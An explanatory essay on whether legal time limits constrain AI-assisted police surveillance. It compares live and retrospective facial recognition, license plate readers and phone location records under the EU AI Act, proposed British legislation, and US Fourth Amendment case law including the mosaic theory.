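# Whether Limits on Real-Time and Retrospective Identification Constrain AI Surveillance

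## Live and retrospective identification, and the kinds of time limit

To identify a person or vehicle by camera, software compares a captured face or license plate with a collection that police or a company already hold. This is live identification if it happens while the person or vehicle is still at or near the camera, and retrospective identification if it happens later, from stored records. Many laws treat the two differently. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, generally forbids police to identify people live in public places but leaves them freer to do so afterwards. AI has made stored video, plate and location records easy to search, and judges, scholars and police disagree about whether rules based on timing still limit surveillance.

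### One frame, two uses

Suppose a street camera films a woman walking past. In live use, software finds her face in the frame and turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for different pictures of the same face. It compares her embedding with those for every face on a watchlist. If one is close enough, an officer nearby gets an alert and decides whether to stop her. *Live facial recognition* (2022), the College of Policing's guidance for British forces, calls the watchlist "predetermined", meaning that police draw it up before the camera starts comparing faces. According to the UK Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), the system deletes the woman's biometric data immediately if she matches nobody on the watchlist, and police destroy the watchlist after each operation.

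In retrospective use, the frame goes into storage. Three weeks later a detective learns of a fraud at the bank, pulls the frame and runs the woman's face against a database of known people. British police do this more than 25,000 times a month on the Police National Database, where the known faces come from photographs police took on arrest. A trained operator checks the possible matches, and an investigating officer reviews any the operator confirms. The footage often comes from shop cameras, phones, dashcams, video doorbells or social media, so the police need not have owned the camera or known about it.

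The detective could also start with a photograph of a known suspect and look for that face across weeks of stored video. Some archives let the detective enter only a place and an hour and get back a list of whoever was there.

These uses require different things in advance. For a live alert, somebody had to put the woman's face on the watchlist before ten past three. Police also have to guess where she will pass and keep an officer close enough to act. Retrospective use requires that the camera recorded everyone and that somebody kept the recording, plus a reference photograph if the aim is to put a name to a face. Nobody has to have singled her out beforehand. Live systems also scan everyone who passes, but the two uses differ in how much information remains the next day about people who interested nobody at the time.

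The US Supreme Court drew the same contrast between GPS trackers and stored phone records in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police who attach a tracker to a car have to decide in advance whom to follow and from when, while stored phone records let them decide afterwards. The Institute for Justice, a law firm suing the city of Norfolk, Virginia, over its license plate cameras, describes officials using the camera database to "go back in time".

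The same device often does both live and retrospective identification. New Hampshire's legal definition of a plate reader, *Number Plate Scanning Device* (New Hampshire General Court, 2016), covers a device that instantly checks each plate against a list, sounds an alarm and also stores a record of every plate it reads. The Code of Virginia, in *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies*, defines the two uses of one system separately. A "notification" is an alert that a passing plate or vehicle matches a database. A "query" is an officer's search of the stored data by full or partial plate, vehicle features, date, time or place. Whether a police force identifies people live or retrospectively therefore depends on how officers use the system, which can't be determined by inspecting the camera. A rule about timing has to govern the officers' conduct.

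### Faces, plates and phones

Three types of record recur in the laws and cases, and the most familiar is faces on video. The usual legal category for these is remote identification, which picks people out at a distance and without their participation. The European Commission's *Recital 17*, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, excludes from this category one-to-one checks that a person is who they claim to be, such as unlocking a phone with one's own face. British police also have an app that lets an officer photograph someone during an encounter and check their identity on the spot. This is live in the plain sense, but it involves one person the officer has already singled out, while most of the argument over live identification is about scanning crowds.

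License plate readers, or ALPRs, photograph passing vehicles and store the plate with the time and place. The Policing Project's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2024), a guide for lawmakers, points out that the name is outdated because current systems can also find and track a vehicle by make, model and color. The watchlist for plates is usually called a hotlist. A match identifies the car, and the registration record identifies the driver only if the owner was driving.

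Phone location records come mainly from phone networks and apps. A phone company's network logs a time-stamped entry, called cell-site location information, each time a phone connects to one of its cell sites, and the company keeps these entries for its own business purposes. These records are fairly coarse. In *Carpenter v. United States*, the Supreme Court's 2018 case on them, they located the suspect about 101 times a day, each time within a sector of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. App records can be much more precise. Google's Location History, the service at issue in *Chatrie*, logged a phone's location about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters, and could estimate which floor of a building it was on. Google moved those records from its servers to users' devices in July 2025, and it told the Court that it can no longer answer police demands for them. Many other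 apps still collect location data, and *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (NC Criminal Law, 2026) gives the Starbucks app as an example.

Unlike camera records, phone records do not have to be matched to a person by appearance, because each device is already linked to a named account. They also track people inside homes and doctors' offices, while a plate reader records only vehicles that pass it.

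### Search, warrant, probable cause and particularity

American disputes over all these records use four terms from the law of the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures. A search is a government act that intrudes on something a person tries to keep private, if society accepts that expectation of privacy as reasonable. Trespassing on someone's property to get information is also a search. Whether an act is a search is settled when the act begins, whatever the police go on to find. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that pointing a thermal imager at a house to detect the heat coming off it is a search, even if the readings show nothing intimate.

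A warrant is a magistrate's permission to search. The Amendment forbids only unreasonable searches, but a police search for evidence of a crime is generally reasonable only if they have a warrant. Emergencies are the most prominent exception.

To get the warrant, police must show probable cause, which the Supreme Court describes as a "fair probability" that they will find evidence of a crime in the place they want to search. The standard is deliberately loose, and magistrates apply it to the facts of each case.

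Particularity requires a warrant to specify its scope, so that officers cannot use it to search indiscriminately. Courts typically look at how large an area and how long a period the search covers. Time therefore matters in American law at two points, when a court decides whether an act is a search and when a magistrate decides how much a warrant may allow.

If looking up a record is not a search, the Fourth Amendment requires no warrant, probable cause or particularity, and any restraint has to come from legislation or the police force's own policy. Virginia's plate reader statute is one such restraint. It lets officers query stored plate data in a criminal investigation if they have reasonable suspicion that someone committed a crime, which is a lower standard than probable cause. It does not require them to get a judge's approval first.

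### Four kinds of time limit

A time limit on surveillance can mean any of four rules, and people often start arguing about one and end up arguing about another.

One kind of time limit separates live from retrospective use. The AI Act makes this distinction and bans police from using live identification in public places, with exceptions. The ban has applied since February 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a system as "real-time" if it captures, compares and identifies "without a significant delay". The definition also covers "limited short delays", so that nobody can evade the rule by waiting a little. Every other remote system is "post", the Act's word for retrospective. The definition gives no figure in minutes or hours. Retrospective identification can also be quick. The Home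 Office describes a case of assault in a woman's home in which police used it to make an identification within ten minutes.

A duration limit instead depends on how many hours or days of a person's movements police examine, regardless of when they examine them. The best-known example is *Carpenter*, in which the Court held that obtaining seven days of cell-site records is a search but left open whether a shorter period might fall outside the Fourth Amendment. In June 2026, *Chatrie*, a case about two hours of phone location data, ruled out that possibility for such data.

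A retention limit requires whoever holds records to delete them after a set period. Virginia police must delete plate data after 21 days unless it is part of an ongoing investigation or case. The New Hampshire General Court's *Use of Number Plate Scanning Devices Regulated* requires police to delete it within three minutes, unless the plate set off an alarm that led to an arrest, a citation or protective custody, or that identified a vehicle in a missing-person or wanted broadcast. The New Hampshire rule was due to be repealed in January 2027, but the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1059* (2026), which the governor signed on May 28, 2026, cancels the repeal.

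The remaining kind of time limit sets how soon police must seek authorisation. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, part of the AI Act, police who use retrospective identification to search for a suspect or a convicted person must request approval from a judicial or administrative authority beforehand or within 48 hours. They need no approval for the initial identification of a potential suspect from verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. The rule is not yet binding because EU legislators have postponed the Act's requirements for such systems to December 2, 2027. For live identification in urgent cases, the Commission's *Recital 35* sets the limit at 24 hours.

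The four kinds of limit affect the same request differently. Suppose that ten days after a burglary, a detective wants to know where a certain car went on the afternoon of the crime. A ban on live identification would not prevent this search, and neither would a seven-day limit on duration, because the search covers only one afternoon. Under Virginia's 21-day retention limit, the record would still exist, but under New Hampshire's three-minute limit, it would almost certainly have been deleted. A rule on authorisation would allow the search and determine only when the application must reach a judge.

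The rules also overlap in their effects. A retention limit caps duration, since nobody can examine sixty days of movements in an archive that holds twenty-one. A short enough limit can also restrict retrospective use while leaving live use available. New Hampshire's limit is so short that police may check passing plates against a list but have almost nothing to search later. The AI Act has the opposite emphasis, restricting live identification of faces more than retrospective identification.

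### Where the positions part

There are four competing positions on how the law should treat timing. Supporters of stricter rules on live identification consider it the more dangerous use, and the AI Act is the law that most fully reflects their view. Supporters of the mosaic theory would judge surveillance by how much it gathers about a person, because many observations that are each lawful alone can together amount to a search. A third group holds that searching the past is the greater power and should face the stricter rule. They have argued this mainly over geofence warrants, which order a company to disclose which devices were in a given area during a given period. A fourth group disagrees with all three and holds that plate readers, live or retrospective, need no special limit because people who travel in public have exposed their movements to anyone who looks.

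The disagreement comes down to five questions:

- Can the law tell live use from retrospective use in practice?
- How far has AI lowered the cost of searching an archive?
- Which harms depend on when identification happens?
- Do limits last once a surveillance system is in place, or do its purposes and users spread beyond what was first approved, as critics who speak of function creep expect?
- What can limits on storage, access and purpose achieve that limits on timing cannot?

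## The case for stricter rules on live identification

Supporters of stricter rules on live identification argue that police have less time to check a live match than one from recorded footage. An officer who gets a live alert may have only a minute or so to compare two pictures before the person walks out of sight. If the software is wrong, an innocent person usually finds out when the officer stops them. A detective who gets the same wrong match from last month's footage has time to ask a colleague, check whether the person was in another city that day and drop the lead, perhaps without the person ever hearing of it.

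The EU's legislators relied on this argument in the AI Act's preamble. *Recital 32*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, cites "the limited opportunities for further checks or corrections" when a system works in real time. It adds that live identification may affect the private lives of a large part of the population, make people feel constantly watched and so deter them from gathering in public. The recital also warns of inaccurate and biased results, but it applies that warning to remote identification in general, so the warning doesn't support stricter rules for live use.

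In *Is it necessary for the EU to prohibit the real-time use*, an essay from before the Act's adoption, the legal scholar Asress Gikay writes that a live error can cause an innocent person to miss a flight, be wrongfully arrested or face a long interrogation. But the case he used to illustrate the danger involved a retrospective match. New Jersey police jailed Nijeer Parks, a Black man, for eleven days after comparing a photograph from a crime scene with one in a database, as Gikay (2026) explains in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*. Retrospective identification gives police time to check a match, but that helps only if they use it.

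The argument can rest on what happens after a false match, even if live systems make no more mistakes than retrospective ones. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in every ten million comparisons. If 50,000 people walk past a camera with 1,000 faces on its watchlist, the system makes fifty million comparisons and produces about five false alerts. A single retrospective search of a database of twenty million faces produces about two false matches. The numbers are similar, but an officer may approach somebody in the street after each false alert, while the false matches from the search appear on an operator's screen.

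At a demonstration, live identification also lets police see who is present while the crowd is still there, so they can question people, turn them back or arrest them. People who expect this may stay at home, even if the system never produces an alert. Critics answer that people may be just as afraid of police identifying them from footage months later.

The remaining argument is that a retrospective search usually starts from a known offence. The detective has a place, a time and one face, while a live system scans thousands of people whom nobody suspects in order to find a few. This contrast is strongest when the detective tries to identify a face in a single frame. It is much weaker when police search weeks of stored video for one suspect, because the software then has to process the faces of everyone in the footage, as a live system would.

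### Older rules on interception and stored data

Lawmakers treated live and stored information differently long before facial recognition. The US Wiretap Act of 1968 governs listening to calls as people make them. Investigators need probable cause to believe the calls will produce evidence of an offence on a statutory list. They must also show that ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous. An order lasts at most thirty days unless a judge renews it. Police must try to avoid recording irrelevant conversations. In an emergency, they can start listening without an order but must apply for one within 48 hours.

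For messages already on a company's servers, Congress set a lower standard in the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Police needed an ordinary warrant for messages up to 180 days old. For older ones, a court order or a subpoena could be enough if police notified the customer. A message could therefore move from the stricter standard to the lower one within seconds, once it reached a server. In *Steve Jackson Games v. United States Secret Service* (1994), a federal appeals court ruled that agents who seized a computer holding unread emails had not intercepted them, because the agents had not acquired the messages during transmission. In 2010, another federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for the contents of emails, regardless of age.

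This looks a lot like the AI Act's approach, with its list of offences and short window for emergencies. But American judges worried mainly about how much police could hear, rather than how fast they could act on it. When the Supreme Court struck down New York's eavesdropping law in *Berger v. New York* (1967), it objected that a single order allowed two months of continuous listening and captured the conversations of anyone who came within range. An archive of continuous video raises the same objection. American law is also sometimes stricter about stored records than about live collection. To collect the addresses on someone's emails as they are sent or received, police need only certify that the information is relevant to an investigation, but to get stored records of the same addresses, they have to give a court specific facts.

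European courts have been more explicit that live collection is worse. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU Court of Justice considered French rules on traffic and location data, which show who contacted whom and where their phones were. It held that real-time access is more intrusive than later access because it allows almost total monitoring of a phone's user. It therefore limited real-time collection to people authorities have a valid reason to suspect of involvement in terrorism. A court or independent body must approve the collection beforehand, or shortly afterwards in urgent cases.

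The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court in Strasbourg, ranked uses of facial recognition in a similar way in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). Moscow police had arrested a man over a peaceful solo protest in the metro, which Gikay notes was only an administrative offence under Russian law. They had apparently used facial recognition twice, first to identify him from pictures online and then to find him in the metro some days later. The judges found that Russia had violated his privacy and freedom of expression. They required strong justification for facial recognition in general and the strongest for live use.

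*Glukhin* and *La Quadrature du Net* are the best legal authority for stricter rules on live identification, but neither supports lenient rules for stored data. *La Quadrature du Net* also barred governments from making phone companies keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight ordinary crime. In *Prokuratuur* (2021), an Estonian case, the EU Court held that when such data allow precise conclusions about someone's private life, police may use them to fight crime only if the crime is serious, even if the request covers a short period. An independent authority must approve the request beforehand unless it is urgent. The AI Act's rules on retrospective identification are more lenient.

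### The AI Act's two regimes

The table compares the Act's rules for police, taken from the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and the European Commission's edition of Article 26.

| | Live, in public places: Article 5 | Retrospective: Article 26(10) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Ban, unless an exception applies and national law permits the use | Permission, with conditions |
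| Purposes | Finding missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing an imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack; finding suspects in listed serious offences | Any criminal offence, proceeding or genuine threat of an offence; finding a specific missing person |
| Who approves | A court or an independent administrative authority, for each use | A court or an administrative authority, for targeted searches for a suspect or convicted person |
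| When | Beforehand, or within 24 hours of an urgent start | Beforehand or within 48 hours, urgent or not |
| Exemption from approval | None | First identification of a potential suspect from verifiable facts directly linked to the offence |
| After a refusal | Police stop at once and delete the data and results | Police stop at once and delete the linked personal data |
| Reporting | Notice of each use to two regulators | A note in the police file for each use, and annual reports to two regulators |
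| Start date | February 2, 2025 | December 2, 2027 |

The exception for using live identification on suspects covers sixteen kinds of offence, from terrorism and murder to drug trafficking and environmental crime. The offence must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. Under any exception, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual". They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, although in urgent cases they can register it later. The authority that approves the use must limit how long it lasts, where it takes place and whom it concerns.

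The urgency rule is narrow on paper. According to the European Commission's edition of Recital 35, the situation must be too urgent for police to get approval first, and they must explain why they did not ask earlier. If the authority refuses approval, police must delete the matches and the data they collected for the operation. The recital exempts from deletion any input that police acquired lawfully under another law. Police could therefore keep footage that an ordinary street camera recorded lawfully, and might search it later under the retrospective rules.

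Those rules follow the defenders' reasoning that a retrospective search starts from a crime. Article 26(10) forbids police to use a system in an untargeted way, without a link to an offence, a proceeding, a threat or a missing person. It limits each use to what is strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence, but the offence need not be serious. The exemption for first identifications covers one of the most common uses, so a detective can run a frame of a suspected fraudster against a database without a judge's approval. Approval matters more when police already have a suspect and want to find that person in other footage.

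Both regimes forbid police to make a decision with adverse legal effects, such as an arrest, based only on the software's output. The Act's general rules for high-risk systems also require two trained people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Gikay points out that countries may waive this requirement for law enforcement if they consider it disproportionate. The two-person check directly addresses the defenders' worry about hurried decisions, but it would also be the hardest safeguard to carry out while a suspect is walking away.

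### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744, delayed the rules on retrospective identification to December 2027. The EU adopted it less than a month before those rules were due to apply on August 2, 2026. The new Article 113 delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III for the high-risk systems in Annex III. Remote biometric identification is the first entry in that annex, and Article 26 is in Section 3, so the delay covers the rules in Article 26(10). The Omnibus did not change the ban on live identification or its start date.

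For almost three years, the Act bans most live use by police but has no binding rule specifically for their retrospective use. Legislators did not plan a gap this long, and it weakens the defenders' case in the meantime, because the ban on untargeted searches, which ties retrospective use to a known offence, does not yet apply. Police must still follow data protection law. The EU's Law Enforcement Directive allows them to process biometric data to identify someone only where this is strictly necessary and, in most cases, only where the law authorises it.

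The campaign network EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) reads the Act more strictly. It argues that police use of retrospective identification is "de-facto banned" in each country until that country updates its laws to meet the Act's conditions. The text of Article 26(10) offers little support for this, because it only allows countries to adopt stricter laws on retrospective use, whereas Article 5 requires a national law for live use. EDRi also wrote before the postponement, when it expected those conditions to apply from about mid-2026.

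Data protection law offers a better argument for EDRi's conclusion. The legal scholars Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas write in *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that many countries merely copied the Directive's article on biometric data into national law. The EU's data protection board considers such a copy too vague to serve as a legal basis for processing. If the board is right, retrospective searches in those countries may already lack a legal basis, regardless of the AI Act's timetable.

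### Whether the exceptions leave the ban with any effect

Giannini and Tas object that the exceptions to the ban on live identification are broad and vague. EU countries define the sixteen offences differently. When the two wrote, for example, only some countries defined rape by lack of consent. A live search could therefore be lawful in one country and illegal in another. It is also unclear who counts as the "specifically targeted individual" when police fear an attack but don't know who is planning it. Giannini and Tas worry that police could scan for people who are not formally suspects. The exceptions may also admit fairly minor drug cases, because the four-year threshold concerns the longest sentence a court could impose.

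EDRi wanted a complete ban and fears that the Act does the opposite of what it promised. It argues that no EU country had explicitly legalised live facial recognition in public, and that the Act now gives governments a model for doing so. EDRi's guide also criticises the Act for excluding borders and migration detention centres from its definition of public places, and for exempting any system that a government uses for national security. The ban covers only law enforcement, so any limits on these uses must come from other laws.

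An exception has no effect until a country passes a law to use it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists several steps before police can lawfully deploy a system. The national legislature must choose which exceptions to adopt, which offences to include and which authority will approve requests. The police must then complete the rights assessment, and the authority must separately find that the particular use is necessary and proportionate. The think tank concludes that the exceptions were designed to permit very little, though it expects practice to differ a good deal between countries.

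EDRi's own guide supports much of this. In it, EDRi accepts that police break the Act if they scan crowds without a national law authorising it, and urges campaigners to stop such laws from passing. EDRi also argues that police can only "confirm" an identity if they already know whom they are looking for, which would rule out speculative scanning. Permanent networks of face-recognition cameras would also be hard to justify, because a specific threat is limited in time and place.

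*Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives an example of what the ban covers: police install mobile cameras with facial recognition in a shopping mall to look for wanted people. British police do much the same from vans, with watchlists of people wanted for many kinds of offence. A German force that copied them without an authorising law would break the Act, and even with one it would have to justify each search by reference to a specific target. The ban therefore has a real effect on routine scanning, but how much scanning remains legal across the EU depends on the legislatures of its twenty-seven member states.

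This also answers Giannini and Tas's complaint that the rules for live and retrospective use are "largely similar". The procedures are alike once a country has passed its law and a case fits an exception. Until then, police may not scan a crowd at all, but nothing in the Act requires a national law before they search recorded footage. The strength of the live ban is a weaker answer to their other complaint, that retrospective use may be more intrusive.

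Gikay defended the exceptions against campaigners who wanted a total ban. He argued that a ban would give up real benefits, such as finding a missing person, while changing little, because police can already get camera footage and private companies collect huge amounts of data about people. The comparison with companies is weak given his view that live use is especially dangerous, because he attributes that danger largely to wrongful arrests and long interrogations, which an advertising company cannot carry out.

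### Britain's proposed law

Britain has no statute specifically for police facial recognition. Forces rely on common law, data protection and human rights law, and guidance. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because the force's rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to deploy the cameras. The government consulted on a new framework between December 2025 and February 2026.

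Liberty, a civil liberties group, responded that Britain should follow the AI Act. The group would ban live facial recognition by default and allow it only for a serious need and with independent authorisation, within a framework that also covers retrospective searches. Gikay now opposes bans and moratoria. His 2026 submission proposes a common test of serious harm for live and retrospective use, and would leave approval of most deployments to a senior police officer. Under his proposal, petty offences could not by themselves justify a live deployment or a search of the passport database, but police could still investigate them with retrospective searches of their own databases.

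A Home Office survey of 3,920 adults gives some support to this shift. According to Gikay, 91 percent of respondents accepted retrospective facial recognition for terrorism and murder, and 88 to 89 percent accepted live use. For antisocial behaviour, the figures were 61 and 56 percent. Respondents were slightly warier of live use, but the seriousness of the offence affected their answers far more than the timing did. The survey measured acceptability, so it can't show whether live use does more harm.

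The government announced its plans on November 4, 2026. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), it intends to create a statutory framework for police and other public bodies, with specific powers and duties and a single independent oversight body. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says that use must be "intelligence led and proportionate", so that officers use the technology only when they believe wanted people could be in an area. This condition makes sense mainly for live use, since a detective searching old footage doesn't need to predict where anyone will be. The condition is far weaker than the AI Act's ban, because officers in a busy town centre can nearly always say that a wanted person could be present.

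The new watchdog could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force that broke the rules, and ministers would consult it when writing a statutory code of practice. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He also asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and which safeguards Parliament would put in the statute and which it would leave to the code. The framework is to be part of the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament when he wrote on November 17.

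## The mosaic theory and the case for judging surveillance by what it accumulates

Supporters of the mosaic theory think the legal test for surveillance should be how much police learn about a person, whether they learn it live or from an archive. A camera that catches a man's car outside a church one Sunday reveals little about him, but a record that places the car there every Sunday for three months, and at a cancer clinic on alternate Tuesdays, reveals his religion and probably an illness. Under the theory, compiling that record can be a search.

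American courts have traditionally looked at each step of an investigation separately and asked whether that step was a search, as the legal scholar Orin Kerr explains in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012). If no single step was a search, the Fourth Amendment does not apply, no matter how much the officers learn in total.

### From one journey to a month of journeys

The theory grew out of *United States v. Knotts* (1983), a Supreme Court case that the police won. Minnesota officers hid a radio beeper in a drum of chloroform and followed the car carrying it to a cabin in Wisconsin, where they later found a drug laboratory. On the way, the driver evaded the officers, and they lost the signal for about an hour until a helicopter picked it up. The Court held that this was not a search, because anyone could have watched the car on public roads. Leroy Knotts, who owned the cabin,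 objected that police could then watch any citizen around the clock without a judge knowing. The Court replied that if "dragnet-type law enforcement practices" ever appeared, it could decide then whether other principles applied.

"Dragnet" could mean watching many people or watching one person for a long time. Three federal appeals courts understood the Supreme Court to mean mass surveillance. The D.C. Circuit's *USA v. Lawrence Maynard* (2010) took the term to mean prolonged surveillance, because Knotts had complained about 24-hour monitoring of "any citizen". A citywide archive fits both readings.

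*Maynard* concerned Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner whom police suspected of dealing cocaine. They had fixed a GPS tracker to his Jeep without a valid warrant and followed it for 28 days. Judge Douglas Ginsburg's opinion for the court reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The Fourth Amendment does not protect what people knowingly expose to the public.
2. Whether they have exposed something depends on what strangers are likely to do, and not on what strangers could lawfully do.
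3. The chance that a stranger would observe all of someone's movements for a month is practically zero, so nobody actually exposes them as a whole.
4. The whole reveals habits, absences and sequences that no single journey reveals, so exposing each journey does not amount to exposing the whole.
5. Society accepts as reasonable the expectation that nobody will compile such a record.
6. Compiling one is therefore a search.

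Ginsburg had authority for most of this. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2000 that bus passengers expect others to handle their bags but not to squeeze them to find out what is inside. In 1989 it had let the FBI withhold criminal records compiled from public documents, because the compilation affected privacy in a way the scattered entries did not. The government had often argued in national security cases that harmless-looking facts could together reveal a secret, which is where the word "mosaic" comes from. At trial, the prosecutor had told the jury to look for the pattern in Jones's movements.

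Hardly anyone disputes that a month of journeys reveals more than a single journey does. Kerr accepts this too, but points out that combining scraps of information used to count as good police work. The theory also depends on the premise that people expose to the public only what others are likely to observe. If exposure meant whatever a stranger could lawfully see, Jones would have exposed the whole month, because officers were free to follow him every day of it. Four judges of the D.C. Circuit who wanted the full court to rehear the case rejected this premise, writing that movements are no less public because no one person sees them all. They asked how unlikely observation must become before public driving turns private. They also objected that Jones had no expectation of privacy in any single location, so adding the locations together could not create one.

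The likelihood premise also makes protection depend on how much surveillance is currently normal. If companies and neighbours routinely recorded every car, a stranger might well be able to reconstruct someone's movements over a month, and on Ginsburg's reasoning the person would have exposed those movements to the public.

### Two concurrences in *Jones*

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the ruling but avoided the mosaic theory. The majority held that police had searched the Jeep by physically attaching a device to it to get information. That reasoning does not protect people whom police track through cameras or phone records, since nobody touches their property. Five justices went further in two separate opinions, which became the theory's main support.

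Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four of them, focused on how long the tracking lasted. He argued that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were practical. Following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft. Police did this only in unusually important cases, so people came to expect that it would not happen to them. Brief tracking on public streets was consistent with that expectation, but long GPS tracking in most investigations was not. Alito declined to say where the line fell, but wrote that police had "surely" crossed it before the four-week mark. He left open whether long tracking might be acceptable for extraordinary offences.

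Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed about long-term tracking but thought short-term tracking could be a problem too. One trip to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer can reveal something private. Police can also gather these records cheaply and secretly, then store and mine them for years. She proposed asking whether people expect the government to record and combine their movements so that it can learn their beliefs and sexual habits "more or less at will".

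Alito's approach leads to a limit on how long surveillance can last. Sotomayor's depends on what police can find out, so even an afternoon's data could be too much. The Court has since moved towards her result for phone records, from seven days in *Carpenter* to two hours in *Chatrie*. Her approach also holds up better as surveillance spreads. Alito admitted that people may come to accept a loss of privacy as inevitable, which would remove the expectation he relied on. Sotomayor partly answered this worry by refusing to treat secrecy as a condition of privacy.

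Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the majority opinion, thought Alito's line was arbitrary. He wrote that nobody had explained why four weeks was too long, or why a large drug conspiracy was not an extraordinary offence. He asked what courts should do when police track a suspected seller of stolen electronics for two days, or a suspected terrorist for six months. Alito answered that police who are unsure can get a warrant.

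### Baltimore's planes and the 45-day store

The Fourth Circuit's *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) applied this reasoning to a citywide archive of aerial photographs. For six months in 2020, a police contractor flew planes over Baltimore with cameras that photographed about 32 square miles every second. In good weather they covered roughly 90 percent of the city for around twelve hours a day. The contract limited the resolution so that each person or vehicle appeared as a single pixel, although the technology allowed more detail.

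The system was almost entirely retrospective. After a murder, shooting, armed robbery or carjacking, analysts went back to the images, found the dots at the scene and tracked them backward and forward in time. They aimed to brief detectives within 18 hours and send a fuller report within 72. A report could include where those people had been, where they went, whom they met and where the people they met had come from. Analysts could also check the dots against street cameras and plate readers along the route. The contract allowed live support only in emergencies, at the police commissioner's written request, so a ban on live identification would have barely affected the program.

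Community activists sued, and a three-judge panel sided with the police. According to *En Banc Court Shoots Down Aerial Surveillance Program* (2021), a post on a blog about the court's decisions, the panel considered the program only short-term surveillance of "pixelated dots". The full court reversed the panel, eight to seven. It held that looking at the stored images is a search, and that police had violated the Fourth Amendment by doing so without a warrant.

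The majority treated access to the stored images as tracking because it let police look back over a suspect's movements. The contractor was to keep the images for 45 days, so anyone who became a suspect had in effect been under observation for the previous six weeks. The majority compared the program to fitting an ankle monitor to everyone in Baltimore.

The city replied that the planes did not fly at night, so analysts lost each dot at sunset. The court answered that the data in *Jones* and *Carpenter* also had gaps. Analysts could follow a dot to a house in the evening and track whoever left it the next morning. Most people sleep at home, and their routines help show which dot is theirs.

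The judges accepted that individual tracks often lasted only a few hours, but they assessed the surveillance by what the archive made possible. That goes considerably further than *Maynard*, where police had actually recorded one man's movements for a whole month. In *Maynard*, the D.C. Circuit had quoted the Supreme Court's statement that potential invasions of privacy, as opposed to actual ones, are not searches. The Baltimore ruling is easier to defend if recording the whole city counts as part of the invasion. The majority pointed out that the government had collected the data itself, unlike in *Carpenter*.

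If the amount of stored data matters, so does whether anyone deletes it. An audit by the Policing Project found that the contractor deleted nothing in the first three months. After that, it kept a whole day's images whenever police asked about any part of that day, which in practice meant keeping the images from most days. The court mentioned the audit but did not rely on it. After the flights ended, the city cut the archive to 14.2 percent of the images, which related to about 200 cases.

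The dissenting judges faulted the majority for not mentioning Baltimore's murder rate. The ruling binds federal trial courts in Virginia as well as Maryland, so it is an important precedent for the challenge to Norfolk's plate readers.

### Kerr's objections and the replies

Kerr named the theory in *D.C. Circuit Introduces “Mosaic Theory” Of Fourth Amendment* (2010), a post published the day the *Maynard* ruling came out. He wrote there that he did not think the theory could work, and two years later he argued in an article that judges would have to answer many questions with no precedent to guide them.

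The best-known problem is where to draw the line. If 28 days of tracking is too long, Kerr asked, what about 14, or 3.6? Police could also set a tracker to switch on for one hour a day over 28 days, and a court would have to decide whether that was 28 days of monitoring or 28 hours. Judges faced this problem almost immediately. Kerr's *Applying the Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011) describes a New York magistrate who had to decide whether the theory applied to phone location records covering three, six and twelve days.

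Courts would also need a rule for grouping observations. Suppose one officer checks a plate reader, a second watches a street camera and a third, in an unrelated case, requests phone records. It is unclear whether these form one mosaic, how long an old observation counts towards it, and whether every technology counts. Kerr also asked which stage the theory regulates. Fourth Amendment law has traditionally governed how police acquire information and left them free to analyse it. If the mosaic forms only when software combines the records, courts would have to regulate analysis, including analysis of data that a private company collected.

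Kerr shares the aim of preserving privacy as technology changes, but he would rather have courts rule that particular steps are always searches, as the Supreme Court did with eavesdropping on a public phone booth in *Katz v. United States* (1967). He also worried that the technology would be obsolete by the time judges had settled the details of a mosaic rule, and that legislators would leave the subject to the courts in the meantime.

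The trial judge in Baltimore had criticized the activists for lumping separate tools together, since police could identify people from the aerial images only with help from street cameras and other records. The Fourth Circuit replied that there was just one search, which occurred when police opened the aerial data, and that the other records mattered only as evidence of what that data could reveal. This reasoning removes the need to add up separate searches, at least where one archive supplies most of the information. It helps less when police combine several sources that each reveal little alone.

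The theory's defenders have mostly conceded that their answers about where to draw the line are rough. A response from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls Kerr's objections "quite forceful" but concludes that some shift towards a mosaic view will be necessary. It argues that cheap monitoring would otherwise deprive the Fourth Amendment of practical effect, much as wiretapping would have done if courts had continued to protect only property. Kerr found that some lower courts accept the theory and others reject it, as the legal scholar Matthew Tokson notes in *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* (2020).

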